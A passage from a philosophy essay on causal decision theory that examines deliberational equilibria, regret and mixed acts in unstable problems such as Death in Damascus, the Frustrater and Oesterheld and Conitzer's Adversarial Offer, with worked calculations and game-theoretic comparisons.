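Someone who violates Desire Reflection may pay money only to end up with what she already had. Arntzenius imagines a customer who has ordered orange juice for two days from now. Today she wants coffee enough to pay 10 cents to switch, but she knows that tomorrow she will want to pay another 10 cents to switch back. She may therefore refuse the first switch, but Arntzenius still finds it deeply worrying that her desires reverse so predictably.

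His main argument needs only a weaker principle, that learning new evidence should not by itself produce a violation. To support it, he imagines a friend who shares the agent's tastes and starting beliefs but has since learned more. The agent should follow that friend's advice, and her better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend. EDT violates the weaker principle in Newcomb's problem, where someone who takes one box can foresee that she will regret it. CDT satisfies the principle if the states are described finely enough. Evidence then affects causal expected utilities only by changing the agent's credences in the states, and her expected future credences equal her current ones.

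Yet a causal theorist can satisfy Desire Reflection and still foresee regret. Suppose that Mary is at 20% and is about to learn what she will do. If she learns that she will shoot, her credence in the lesion rises to 60% and shooting is worth −14. If she learns that she will refrain, it falls to 10% and shooting is worth 6. Weighted by her act credences, the average is

0.2 × (−14) + 0.8 × 6 = 2,

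which is what shooting is worth to her now. The average hasn't moved, so she obeys Desire Reflection, but whichever act she decides on, she will wish she had decided on the other. Plommer notes that Arntzenius's complaint about unstable decisions therefore rests on Piaf's maxim separately from Desire Reflection.

Arntzenius makes the complaint using another of Egan's cases. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He is 99% sure that he isn't one, so the expected value of pressing is 8.9. But if he presses the button he is 90% likely to be a psychopath, and if he doesn't he certainly isn't. The expected value of pressing therefore falls to −89 once he decides to press and rises to 10 once he decides not to.

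Arntzenius's solution is to require that a rational person's credences be in equilibrium when she finishes deliberating. Johnny's are in equilibrium when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will press is 10/99. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 and 10/110, but pressing would still have an expected utility of 1 at those credences.) Arntzenius also says that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, so the step-by-step model only shows that an equilibrium exists. If there are several, she should be in one with at least as much utility as any other.

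Whether this frees Johnny from regret depends on what we count as his decision. Arntzenius tentatively takes the decision to be the state of credence itself. He prefers this to the idea of a chance device because people hardly ever have a suitable one, and having one would give them a different decision problem. Johnny's credences give him no reason to change them, so in that sense he regrets nothing. But on this view decision theory evaluates only the rationality of credences, not of acts, which Arntzenius himself calls odd. And if Johnny presses the button, he will then think it 90% likely that he is about to die.

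### What should Mary do if she stops early?

Armendt defends CDT without either requirement. His answer to Egan, which he calls the Simple Response, is that CDT endorses shooting when Mary is fairly sure she doesn't have the lesion, and refraining once she thinks she does. Egan criticises the first endorsement using the beliefs she has later. Similarly, Armendt says we feel that she ought to refrain because we take one step of deliberation with her, see that a shooter probably has the lesion, and stop. Another step would show us that someone who refrains probably doesn't have it and would probably have hit if she had shot.

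The three philosophers agree about much of what happens at equilibrium, and differ mainly about an agent who hasn't reached it:

| | Mary has to act while her credence in the lesion is 20% | Mary has reached 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius | Her credences are already irrational | Her credences are rational, and the theory doesn't judge the act |
| Joyce | She shouldn't act yet, if thinking further is free | She may pick either act |
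| Armendt | She should shoot | She may pick either act |

Arntzenius presents his theory as new. Joyce says that he is only spelling out the old one, but Armendt classes Full Information as an addition and notes that it gives no guidance when deliberation has disadvantages. Joyce would agree that Mary may sometimes act before reaching equilibrium, such as when delay would do her too much harm. In practice, then, Joyce and Armendt disagree only about an agent who could keep deliberating without disadvantage but doesn't. I find Joyce more convincing about this case. If Mary is interrupted at 20%, her present utilities are the best guide she has, as Skyrms also held. But if she chooses to stop there, she is ignoring evidence she already has.

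Armendt is also less troubled by regret than Arntzenius is. Every outright choice in an unstable problem gives the agent grounds for regret, but Armendt agrees with Joyce that this doesn't make the choice irrational.

He adds that few people could calculate an equilibrium in a complicated case, where the payoffs and correlations are uneven. They may not need to, because an agent who recognises that her deliberation would end in a tie can just pick one of the tied acts now. But she has to know which acts would be tied, and declining is never one of them for the buyer facing the seller's boxes.

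None of the three satisfies someone who shares Egan's intuition, because each allows Mary to shoot. Given the correlation assumed above, people in her position who shoot get −14 on average, and those who refrain get 0. A causal theorist won't accept those averages as a reason to refrain, for the same reason that she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Plommer's charge of miscalculation

At equilibrium, shooting and refraining are both worth 0 to Mary. Plommer argues that it is a mistake to infer that a mixed act, which has her shoot with probability 0.3, is also worth 0, and that Arntzenius's theory depends on this mistake. The inference seems valid because the mixed act can only result in shooting or refraining.

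He illustrates the mistake with a bet. Someone is about to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs with equal probability. A $100 bet at even odds that Tim is a cat would be fair, and so would a bet that he is a dog. A friend proposes betting that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. This is certain to lose, although it always results in one of the two bets that looked fair, because Tom's species, which determines the bet, is perfectly correlated with Tim's, which determines who wins.

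Mary's mixed act has the same fault. Of the people who shoot, 60% have the lesion. If she is 30% likely to shoot and 25% likely to have the lesion, the probability that she shoots given that she has it is 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.25, or 72%. Given that she doesn't have it, the probability is only 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.75, or 16%. She therefore shoots mostly when she would miss, and the mixed act is worth

0.25 × 0.72 × (−30) + 0.75 × 0.16 × 10 = −4.2.

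Either outright act is still worth 0 at those credences, so she would prefer both of them to the mixture.

In Plommer's own, starker example, a perfect predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes the agent won't open, and she gets an extra $10 for opening box A. At equilibrium she is 55% confident that she will open A, and each box is worth $55 to her. Averaging these values makes the mixed act worth $55 as well. But the predictor foresees which box she will open, so she can never get the $100, and the mixed act is worth only 0.55 × $10 = $5.50.

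He also proves a general result about unstable problems with two acts, A and B, and two states. As before, U(A | B) is the value of A on the supposition that the agent performs B. Let M be a mixed act that results in A with probability p. If the agent's credences in the states depend only on which act she ends up performing, then

U(M | M) = p × U(A | A) + (1 − p) × U(B | B),

U(A | M) = p × U(A | A) + (1 − p) × U(A | B).

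The second value exceeds the first whenever U(A | B) is greater than U(B | B), which must hold if B is unratifiable. So once she has settled on the mixture, she would rather perform A outright, and the same reasoning applies to B. No mixed act is ratifiable in such a case. The result doesn't cover predictors who foresee only the odds the agent sets and not how the chance turns out. Averaging is correct against those predictors, and the right mixture is ratifiable.

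A defender of mixed acts might object that a die roll doesn't depend on whether Mary has a lesion. If a die settles what she does, she should be equally likely to shoot with or without the lesion, and the mixture would be worth 0 after all. Plommer answers that her shooting would then be no evidence about the lesion, which contradicts the description of the case. That seems right about the problem as stated, but it also means that an agent with such a die would be in a different and easier position.

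Arntzenius has a better reply, since he never meant a mixed decision to be the use of a chance device. If it is only a state of credence, there is no separate act whose utility he could have miscalculated. Plommer grants this and, for Joyce's reasons, agrees with Arntzenius about which credences a rational agent ends up with. But Plommer concludes that Arntzenius's theory no longer guarantees a choice that the agent won't regret. Joyce must drop his claim that a mixed act is as good as picking, but he gives up less than Arntzenius because he can still say that Mary may pick either act outright.

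Plommer isn't sure how the agent manages to shoot. As her finger moves towards the trigger, she grows more confident that she will shoot, and refraining starts to look better. Either she keeps her equilibrium credences until it is too late to stop, which Plommer finds implausible, or she shoots even though she now considers it worse than refraining. Keeping her credences that long seems less strange for an instantaneous choice, such as pressing a key, than for a ride to Aleppo.

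### Can a deliberator have act credences?

All of this assumes that Mary has a credence that she will shoot, which Levi would deny. Wolfgang Spohn had already argued in 1977 that a model of rational decision shouldn't contain probabilities for the acts under consideration.

Joyce's reply that such credences may exist even where bets can't measure them doesn't explain what act credences are based on. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that an agent's beliefs about her immediately available acts are closely tied to the causes of those acts. When she becomes convinced that she will shoot, she gives herself good evidence that she will. This evidence can outweigh any correlations she believed in beforehand, and Joyce concludes that deliberators are free to believe what they want about their own acts.

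This freedom is hard to reconcile with Skyrms's model, in which each round of deliberation determines which way the agent's act credences should move. If Mary can believe what she likes about whether she will shoot, she could become certain immediately. Perhaps Joyce can answer that Mary is free to do so but couldn't remain certain. If she were certain that she would shoot, she would see refraining as better, but she also believes that she does what she sees as best. Equilibrium is still the only state in which those beliefs are consistent, however she reaches it.

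Levi's and Spohn's objection is weaker against ratificationism than against the deliberational versions of CDT. The ratifiability test requires only credences in the states given each act, and an agent can have those without assigning any probability to the acts.

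## Where does deliberation end when the seller offers the boxes?

Suppose the buyer in the Adversarial Offer starts with credence 0.6 in declining and 0.2 in buying each box. As before, the seller is right three times in four, and when she is wrong she is equally likely to have made either of the other two predictions. His credence that she predicted B1 is then 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.25. B1 is therefore 75% likely to hold $3, and buying it is worth $1.25. Buying B2 is worth the same, and declining is worth nothing. Buying either box is worth more than the status quo, which is worth $0.50, so he becomes more confident that he will buy.

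The table shows how his deliberation proceeds under Joyce's rule, with $1 added to every payoff so that none is negative. In the last two columns, the seller makes different mistakes. Whenever she is wrong about someone who buys a box, she had predicted that they would buy the other box.

| Round | Credence in declining (errors split evenly) | Value of each box | Credence in declining (errors name the other box) | Value of each box |
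|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | $1.25 | 0.60 | $1.18 |
| 1 | 0.40 | $1.06 | 0.41 | $0.96 |
| 2 | 0.24 | $0.92 | 0.26 | $0.79 |
| 3 | 0.14 | $0.82 | 0.16 | $0.68 |
| Limit | 0 | $0.69 | 0 | $0.50 |

The agent soon stops seriously considering declining and ends up undecided between the boxes. He values each at 50 or 69 cents, depending on how the seller errs, but the expected payoff of each box, conditional on buying it, is still −$0.25.

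Starting closer to certainty only delays this. A buyer who starts out 99% sure that he will decline is slightly more likely to buy than not after five rounds. His credence in declining shrinks to zero from any starting point, as long as he gives all three options some credence. Write d for his credence in declining, and a₁ and a₂ for his credences in buying each box. Each round divides d²/(a₁a₂) by the product of the two boxes' values, counting the added $1. If the predictor's errors are evenly split, that product is never below 1.96, so the ratio shrinks to zero. Since a₁a₂ can't exceed ¼, d must shrink to zero too.

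A buyer who starts certain that he will decline stays certain under Joyce's rule, as Mary did. But this state isn't a deliberational equilibrium, since he values each box at about $1.63 and the status quo at nothing.

Other rules that seek the good have the same single equilibrium, which is equal credence in the two boxes. He can't give declining any credence in equilibrium, because the status quo would then be worth the same as declining, $0, while one of the boxes is always worth at least 50 cents. He also can't be certain of one box, because the other would then look better.

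### Why no credences favour declining

The way the buyer's credences move turns out not to matter, because no credences at all would make declining the best act. Suppose that some weighted average of two acts, A and B, beats a third act C in every state. For some weight λ between 0 and 1, and for every state K,

λ × u(A, K) + (1 − λ) × u(B, K) > u(C, K).

Multiplying each inequality by the agent's credence in K and adding them up gives

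λ × U(A) + (1 − λ) × U(B) > U(C).

An average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it, so A or B must have a higher causal expected utility than C.

In the Adversarial Offer, C is declining and λ can be one half. If the seller predicted that the buyer would buy a box, one box yields a gain of $2 and the other a loss of $1, for an average gain of $0.50. If she predicted that he would decline, each box yields a gain of $2. Deliberation only replaces one set of credences with another, so it can never lead to a recommendation to decline. The proof uses the average only as a step in the calculation, so it doesn't assume that the buyer can choose a box by tossing a coin.

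Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe a case with the same structure, the Frustrater. An agent may take an envelope containing $40, box A or box B. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. If she predicted that the agent would take one box, she put all the money in the other. If she predicted the envelope, she put $50 in each box. The causal expected utilities of the boxes always sum to $100, so they can't both be below $40. Yet Spencer and Wells think that the agent is rationally required to take the envelope. They assume that the agent can't randomise, or that the predictor would detect and punish randomising.

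Deliberation doesn't help here either. Solomon (2025) points out in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that leaning towards the envelope makes the boxes look better, so the agent's credence that she will take the envelope falls to zero. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and splits her errors evenly, each box is worth $50 to the agent at equilibrium, but its expected payoff given that she takes it is $7.50. The agent gives up a sure $40 but can't leave with less than she brought. The buyer's case is worse because he pays for a box with his own money.

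Spencer and Wells also give an everyday version without a predictor. A commuter can drive home by either of two highways or take a ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but he doesn't know which is which today. He thinks commuters reason alike, so if he chooses one highway, many others have probably chosen it too and the other is faster.

As described, though, this case doesn't have the structure of the Frustrater. If the commuter thinks the two highways are equally likely to be the slow one, their average time is worse than the ferry's, and CDT recommends the ferry. To match the Frustrater, the faster highway has to save him more time than the slower one adds, compared with the ferry. If the ferry takes 60 minutes and the highways take 20 and 80, the highways average 50, and CDT won't recommend the ferry whatever his credences about which highway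 is slow.

### How the buyer picks a box

At equilibrium the buyer is indifferent between B1 and B2. Joyce says the buyer may pick either. Whether the buyer then loses money depends on how well the seller can predict his pick. Suppose 800 buyers reach equilibrium, half of them take each box, and the seller's record is as good as they believe.

| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
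|---|---|---|---|
| 400 buyers who take B1 | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| 400 buyers who take B2 | 50 | 300 | 50 |

B1 is full for 450 of the 800 buyers, or about 56%, which is why each of them values it at 69 cents. But only 100 of those 450 take it. The same is true of B2. Altogether the buyers pay $800 and get $600 back. They value each box accurately, but they tend to take the box that is empty in their own case.

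An agent may have no reason for a pick, but something still causes it, and a predictor can learn the cause. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically. They also cite rock-paper-scissors, in which people have a strong motive to be unpredictable but mostly fail. By October 2020, an online program that predicts its opponents' moves had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

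The buyer stays at equilibrium only while he doesn't know how he will break the tie, so he can't use what the seller knows about his habits.

Making the boxes slightly different doesn't remove the tie. If B1 always contains an extra cent, a buyer who thinks the two predictions equally likely strictly prefers B1, and anyone who knows this can predict his choice. For a buyer who deliberates to equilibrium, the extra cent raises his credence that he will choose B1 to about 50.3%. He then thinks the seller is slightly more likely to have predicted B1 than B2, which exactly cancels the extra cent. He is indifferent again, and the seller can still exploit whatever habit decides his pick.

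A causal theorist could blame the loss on the buyer's habit, since CDT doesn't tell him which box to pick. But CDT does tell him not to decline, and he will then lose money through any habit the seller can predict. The theorist might add that a true follower of CDT would be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply with the example of a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has. She can predict it perfectly, so on this proposal it couldn't count as following CDT, which they find unsatisfactory.

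### Should the buyer care that he will probably regret it?

The buyer at equilibrium can foresee that he will regret his purchase. Joyce argues that foreseen regret needn't be warranted. When the buyer chooses, he doesn't know which box is empty. His later regret will depend on evidence that he gets only by choosing, and if he had decided on the other box, he would have regretted that instead. Given what he believes when he chooses, declining means passing up a box that is more likely full than empty.

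Critics can reply that he doesn't need to know which box is empty. Before he chooses, he knows that three in four buyers find their box empty, and he has no reason to think he is an exception. He can therefore be 75% confident that the box he buys will be empty, even though he is less than 50% confident that B1 is empty and less than 50% confident that B2 is.

But someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the same kind of knowledge. She can be confident in advance that the opaque box will be empty, and causal theorists still tell her to take both. Critics who count the average loss against buying need to explain how the two cases differ.

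Spencer and Wells explain the difference in wealth by what the agents have to choose from, without implying that anyone chose badly. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem nearly always choose in a room that contains more than $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always choose in a room that contains $1,000. Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, argues that this explanation isn't available in the Frustrater, because the options typically total $140 whichever choice the agent makes. Someone who takes the envelope has typically had options worth $40, $50 and $50, and someone who takes a box has typically had options worth $40, $0 and $100.

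In the Adversarial Offer, people who decline usually face more full boxes than buyers do, two rather than one. But this extra money can't explain why they end up better off, because they take nothing from the boxes. They do better because they keep their dollar, which every buyer could also have done, whatever the seller had predicted.

The two cases also differ by a standard that causal theorists accept. They say that someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem makes the best of her situation, because she always gets the best result that any of her options would have brought her. Three in four buyers can't say this, and neither can anyone who declines. Given what is in the boxes, those buyers get the worst result available, losing $1 when declining would have brought them $0 and the other box $2. Those who decline pass up a gain of $2, since at least one box is always full.

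Borchert also compares the cases by supposing that all the boxes are transparent. In that version of Newcomb's problem, both causal and evidential theorists take both boxes, although people who stubbornly take one still end up richer. This makes the argument from wealth look unreliable. The Frustrater has no transparent version, because any reasonable agent who could see the money would take the fullest box and prove the predictor wrong. The seller's offer has no transparent version either, because a buyer who could see inside would buy a full box.

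Spencer and Wells want to explain why the agent should disregard causal expected utility in the Frustrater but follow it in Newcomb's problem. They argue that a quantity can guide an agent only if she has "stable access" to it. This means that she can know of some option that it maximises the quantity, and could still know this supposing she takes that option. She can know this about taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but not about any option in the Frustrater. There, if she knows which box she will take, the other box looks better, and if she doesn't know, her choice surprises her and causal expected utility hasn't guided it.

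This applies to the buyer too, since none of his options is ratifiable. Joyce could answer that causal expected utility still guided him away from declining, and left unguided only the pick between tied boxes, as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins. But the shopper's preference, unlike the buyer's, doesn't change when he notices which one he is reaching for. Stable access only removes the objection to declining and doesn't give the buyer a reason to decline, so Spencer and Wells need a further theory of which quantity should guide the agent instead.

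Their position also has a consequence that most causal theorists won't accept. In another of their cases, the Semi-Frustrater, an agent presses a white or a black button with either hand, and a predictor has put $100 in the box connected to the button she predicted the agent wouldn't press. The agent gets an extra $5 for pressing with the right hand. But the predictor is right 90% of the time about people who use their right hand and only 50% about people who use their left. The right-hand group therefore averages $15 and the left-hand group $50, although everyone chooses in a room that contains $105.

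Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should use her left hand. Yet whichever button she presses, and whatever the predictor did, she would have got $5 more by pressing it with her right hand. They reject the principle that it is never rational to choose an act that another act beats in every state when the choice doesn't affect the state. That principle is the usual reason for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they have to defend taking both boxes on other grounds. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, combine the Frustrater with Newcomb's problem to show how difficult it is to hold that taking both boxes and taking the envelope are both rational.

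A causal theorist who wants the buyer to decline could keep the dominance principle and change how the agent weighs uncertain payoffs. No single purchase is better than declining in every state, because each box is empty in some states.

### A buyer who dislikes risk

Solomon thinks people favour the envelope in the Frustrater because they are averse to risk. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, which allows an agent to be risk-averse about utility itself, not just about money. Such an agent values an option by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is her credence that she will do at least that well. Standard expected utility is the special case where r(p) = p. Solomon's example is r(p) = p², which gives chances of improvement less weight.

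A lottery with an 89% chance of 1 unit of utility, a 10% chance of 2 and a 1% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 1.09. With r(p) = p², the lottery is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the agent prefers a guaranteed unit, as many people do.

In the Frustrater, suppose the agent has credence 0.5 that the predictor predicted the envelope and 0.25 for each box. With this risk function, each box is worth $31.25, which is less than the envelope. If a 90% accurate predictor splits her errors evenly, deliberation ends with all three options tied and the agent about 85% confident that they will take the envelope. The agent still isn't required to take it, but Solomon thinks this result is close enough to what people find intuitive.

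He argues that causal theorists can't demand more than this. They would have to appeal to the average losses of people who take boxes to insist on the envelope whatever the agent's attitude to risk, and they already reject that reasoning in Newcomb's problem. A theorist who thinks this kind of risk aversion is irrational can instead dismiss the intuition, as she dismisses the preference for the guaranteed unit in the lottery.

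The same remedy works less well for the seller's boxes. The worst outcome of a purchase is a loss of $1, and a full box improves on it by $3. If the buyer's credence that the box is full is q, the box is worth

−1 + 3q².

This is positive only if q is above about 58%. If he thinks he is equally likely to take either box and is certain he won't decline, and the predictor's errors are split evenly, q is 56.25%. Each box is then worth about −$0.05, so he should decline.

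However, leaning towards declining makes him more confident that both boxes are full. Once his credence in declining rises above about 5%, the boxes look better again. Deliberation therefore ends with all three options tied. His credence in declining is then just under 5%, and the rest is divided equally between the boxes. If the seller, when wrong about someone who buys a box, has always predicted that they would buy the other one, the agent's final credence in declining is about 21%. In both cases the agent may decline, which standard CDT never allows, but he is still much more confident that he will buy.

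Declining is stable only if the buyer would still refuse the boxes when he is sure that he will decline. In that case, each box has a 7/8 chance of containing $3. A buyer who wouldn't pay $1 for that chance would be so averse to risk that he would also turn down many excellent bets that have nothing to do with predictors.

The seller can also change how much money she puts in the boxes. Suppose she is right 90% of the time and puts $5 instead of $3 in each box she fills. Whatever the buyer's credences, he thinks at least one box has at least a 50% chance of being full, and he values buying it at 5 × 0.25 − 1 = $0.25 or more. The seller makes an average profit of $0.50 per sale. Any seller who is right more than 75% of the time can choose an amount that makes the scheme profitable against a buyer with this risk function.

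It is also doubtful that risk aversion explains why people want to decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that their buyer is risk-neutral, and the stakes are only a dollar. Someone might pay $1 for a coin toss that pays $3 on heads, yet refuse to buy a box from the seller. An agent with r(p) = p² would refuse the coin toss, because buying it is worth −$0.25 to them. A person who accepts it and still declines the boxes must be responding to something other than risk, presumably the seller's ability to predict him. Solomon's explanation is more plausible for the Frustrater, where many people would also prefer $40 to an ordinary coin toss for $100.

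### A buyer without exact credences

All the results so far assume that the buyer has an exact credence in each prediction. Borchert argues that the buyer's evidence doesn't support one. He compares the buyer's situation to a case from Scott Sturgeon, in which an opaque box holds three blue balls, one of them with a red spot, and an unknown assortment of other balls. If someone draws a ball, her credence that it has a red spot given that it is blue should be 1/3. But she has no good basis for an exact credence that it has a red spot.

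A predictor's record gives the buyer similar evidence. It supports exact credences about the prediction conditional on each act, but not exact unconditional credences about the prediction. CDT needs the unconditional credences, so on Borchert's view it makes no recommendation in the Frustrater and can't be blamed for a bad one. If an agent forms exact credences anyway and loses money, only her irrational credences are at fault. Borchert thinks the same considerations apply to the Adversarial Offer.

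One might object that the agent doesn't need exact credences to rule out the envelope, because some box beats it whatever her credences are. Borchert replies that this inference relies on a bad principle. Suppose act A pays $10 in both of two possible states, while B pays $11 in the first and nothing in the second, and C does the reverse. In each state, either B or C pays more than A, but A is still the sensible choice for anyone who isn't confident about the state.

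That example is less like the Frustrater than it seems. B and C average $5.50 in each state, so A has the highest causal expected utility for a wide range of credences. The two boxes in the Frustrater average $50 in each state, which is more than the envelope contains. But that average proves that a box is better only if the agent has a single set of credences or can randomise, and Borchert's agent may not meet either condition.

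Such an agent needs another rule. She can represent her opinion by a set of credence functions, each of which gives every option a causal expected utility. Isaac Levi's rule permits an act only if it is best on at least one function in the set. As Borchert notes, the rule still excludes the envelope. By the earlier proof, it also excludes declining the seller's offer.

The cautious rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention compares acts by their lowest value on any function in the set. Suppose the buyer's set includes every credence function compatible with the seller's 75% accuracy and evenly split errors. B1 has its lowest value, −$0.25, on the function he would have if he were certain of taking B1. B2's lowest value is also −$0.25, and declining is worth $0 on every function, so he declines. Each box's lowest value here equals its conditional payoff, although the buyer never ranks acts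 by conditional payoff.

A rule based on regret gives the same result. On each function, an act's regret is how far its value falls below that of the best act, and the agent picks the act whose greatest regret is smallest. The greatest regret is about $1.63 for declining and $1.88 for buying either box, so the buyer declines.

Both rules depend heavily on how wide the set is. If every function in the buyer's set makes him at most 80% likely to take each box, then B1 and B2 are each worth at least 12.5 cents on every function. He then buys under the cautious rule, and the seller profits as before. The rule protects him only if his set includes a function on which he is nearly certain to take B1 and another on which he is nearly certain to take B2.

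Declining is no more stable under the cautious rule than it was for the risk-averse buyer. Once the buyer has decided to decline, his evidence supports exact credences about the prediction, and each box is worth about $1.63 to him under any of these rules. He can keep declining only if he doesn't let his decision affect what he believes about the prediction.

Borchert thinks the agent shouldn't let his credences about which box he will choose affect his choice. Using them makes his opinions unstable, and Borchert finds it absurd for him to treat a high credence that he will choose one box as a reason to choose the other. In Borchert's example, a friendly predictor has put $100 in a black box if she predicted black, or $10 in a silver box if she predicted silver. An agent with a slight compulsion towards shiny things thinks she will probably choose silver. If she uses that credence, the silver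 box looks better, even though choosing it makes her slightly sad and she knows the black box could hold much more.

Causal theorists who accept act credences can reply that the buyer treats his leaning towards B1 as evidence about what the seller predicted, not as a reason in itself. A glimpse of her notes would be the same kind of evidence, and it would clearly be relevant. They can also say that his credences stop changing at equilibrium, so they are unstable only while he deliberates. In the example with the friendly predictor, choosing silver and choosing black are both equilibria, and Arntzenius already requires the agent to be in the one with more utility.

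The cautious rule therefore conflicts with deliberational CDT. The cautious buyer keeps his dollar by ignoring the evidence his own leanings provide, but Joyce's Full Information principle requires him to use that evidence. Borchert acknowledges the related problem that the cautious rule can lead an agent to refuse new information.

The rule also leads the agent to refuse good offers from people who can't predict him. Suppose a stranger has put $3 in one of two boxes by some unknown method and sells either for $1. The buyer's set may include credence functions on which B1 is almost certainly empty and others on which B2 is, so he declines both under the cautious rule. Yet buying a box from this stranger gives him no evidence that it is empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that some philosophers require a rational agent to accept at least one of two complementary bets, as anyone who maximises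 expected utility with a single credence function does. The philosopher Seamus Bradley denies that an agent without exact credences must meet this requirement. If Bradley is right, turning down both boxes is at least permissible, though it may still be a missed opportunity.

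## Is the deliberator playing a mixed strategy against the seller?

A buyer who deliberates to equilibrium has credence 1/2 that he will buy each box and credence 0 that he will decline. If the seller couldn't predict him, a good player would choose between the boxes with those same probabilities and make money. A defender of deliberational CDT might therefore say that the buyer plays well and loses only because the seller is so skilled. Whether that is right depends on what game they are playing.

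### The offer as a game

The table shows the buyer's payoffs. The seller keeps the money in any box he leaves behind, so her payoff is always the negative of his, and the game is zero-sum.

| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| He takes B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| He declines | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose that the seller can't predict the buyer and has to fill exactly one box. The last column disappears, and the buyer has no reason to decline, because the two boxes are worth 50 cents on average. The game is then a form of matching pennies. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, describes the usual version, in which Ann and Bob each place a coin heads up or tails up. Ann wins both coins if they match, and Bob wins both if they don't. The buyer is in Bob's position, since he wins by avoiding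 the box the seller left empty. The stake is $1.50 instead of a coin, and the seller also pays him 50 cents each time they play.

If Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails outright, the loser will always wish to have done the opposite. But if each of them tosses a fair coin, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that nearly every game has one if the players may use mixed strategies, which is game theory's term for mixed acts. In the buyer's game, he takes each box half the time and the seller empties each box half the time, so he averages

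0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

He can secure this average whatever she does, and she can stop him from getting more. A seller with no ability to predict would be foolish to offer boxes on these terms. Filling both boxes never brings her more than filling one and sometimes brings her less, so the equilibrium stays the same when we put the last column back.

If the seller, when wrong about a buyer, always predicts that he will take the other box, the deliberator's beliefs about both players match this equilibrium. He considers himself equally likely to take either box and her equally likely to have emptied either, and he values each box at 50 cents.

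### From deliberation to Nash equilibrium

Arntzenius uses a result of Skyrms's to explain why deliberation and game theory can give the same numbers. Each player treats the other players' acts as she would treat any other state of the world. She then deliberates in the usual way, adjusting her credences about the other players as well as about herself. Each player has equilibrium credences, but nothing so far ensures that different players' credences agree, so Ann might settle on beliefs about Bob that he doesn't share.

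Arntzenius adds several conditions under which the deliberational equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. All the players start with the same credences about everyone's acts, and these credences treat the acts as probabilistically independent. Each player deliberates to equilibrium, knows the others' updating rules, and uses those rules to update her credences about what they will do. It doesn't matter whether the players deliberate causally or evidentially, because nobody's act is evidence about anyone else's. Arntzenius admits that these assumptions are strong.

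Suppose the buyer and a seller who can't predict him both think that he is 60% likely to take B1 and that she is equally likely to empty either box. He has no reason to change his mind, but she does better by emptying B1. Under Joyce's rule, with each player's payoffs raised to run from 1 to 4, the credence that she will empty B1 rises to 56%. B2 now looks better to him. After another round, the credence that he will take B1 has fallen to 56%, while the credence that she will empty it has risen to 62%. Their credences would settle only at 50% each, but under this rule they circle that point in widening loops and never reach it. The theorem identifies the equilibria, but as Arntzenius notes, whether the players reach one depends on their starting credences and their rules.

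### Whose uncertainty makes a strategy mixed?

Even in matching pennies, a player has no positive reason to toss the coin. If Bob tosses his, Ann does equally well with heads, tails or any mixture of the two. Zollman reports a response to this puzzle that many game theorists now accept, quoting a 1995 paper by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger. On this view, each player makes a definite choice, and her mixed strategy represents the other players' uncertainty about it.

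A simplified poker game, which Zollman takes from Richard Bellman and David Blackwell, shows how this can work. Two players each put in $1 and receive a card with a number between 0 and 1. One player's card is face up. The other keeps his card hidden and may bet a further $2, which the first player must match or fold. If the visible card is 0.6, the player with the hidden card should bet whenever his card is higher and bluff with a third of the lower ones. He can choose that third in advance, for example every card below 0.2. He then always knows whether he is bluffing, but his opponent faces the same odds as if a die had decided when to bluff. John Harsanyi later showed that in most games, small private differences in what players want can play the same role as the hidden card.

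On this reading, the buyer's mixed strategy is the seller's credences about what he will pick. The habit that decides his pick could serve as his hidden card if she knew nothing about it, but she has studied it. Suppose again that whenever she wrongly predicts one box, he takes the other. When she predicts B1, she thinks he is 75% likely to take B1 and 25% likely to take B2. As far as she can tell, he is playing a lopsided strategy, and she makes her best reply by emptying B1.

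Arntzenius reads mixed decisions as the deliberator's final credences. Zollman would also say that someone who finishes deliberating and is still unsure what she will do has chosen a mixed strategy. The buyer is playing a mixed strategy in that sense, but it doesn't protect him. Zollman observes that a coin helps the traveller in Death in Damascus only because Death can't predict how it will land. If she could go to Aleppo for certain without Death foreseeing it, she would have no use for the coin.

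### Correlated choices

The players' choices in a Nash equilibrium are independent, but the buyer's choice and the seller's prediction are not independent of each other. The next table shows this for a buyer who takes each box half the time.

| | Independent choices | Seller right three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| He takes B1 and B1 is empty | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| He takes B1 and B2 is empty | 1/4 | 1/8 |
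| He takes B2 and B1 is empty | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| He takes B2 and B2 is empty | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| His average result | $0.50 | −$0.25 |

In both columns the buyer takes each box half the time, and each box is empty half the time. The causal expected utility of a box depends only on how likely it is to be empty, so he values each box at 50 cents in both. Arntzenius's derivation assumes that the players start out believing their acts are independent. It doesn't apply to the second column, because the buyer there knows that his act and the prediction are not independent.

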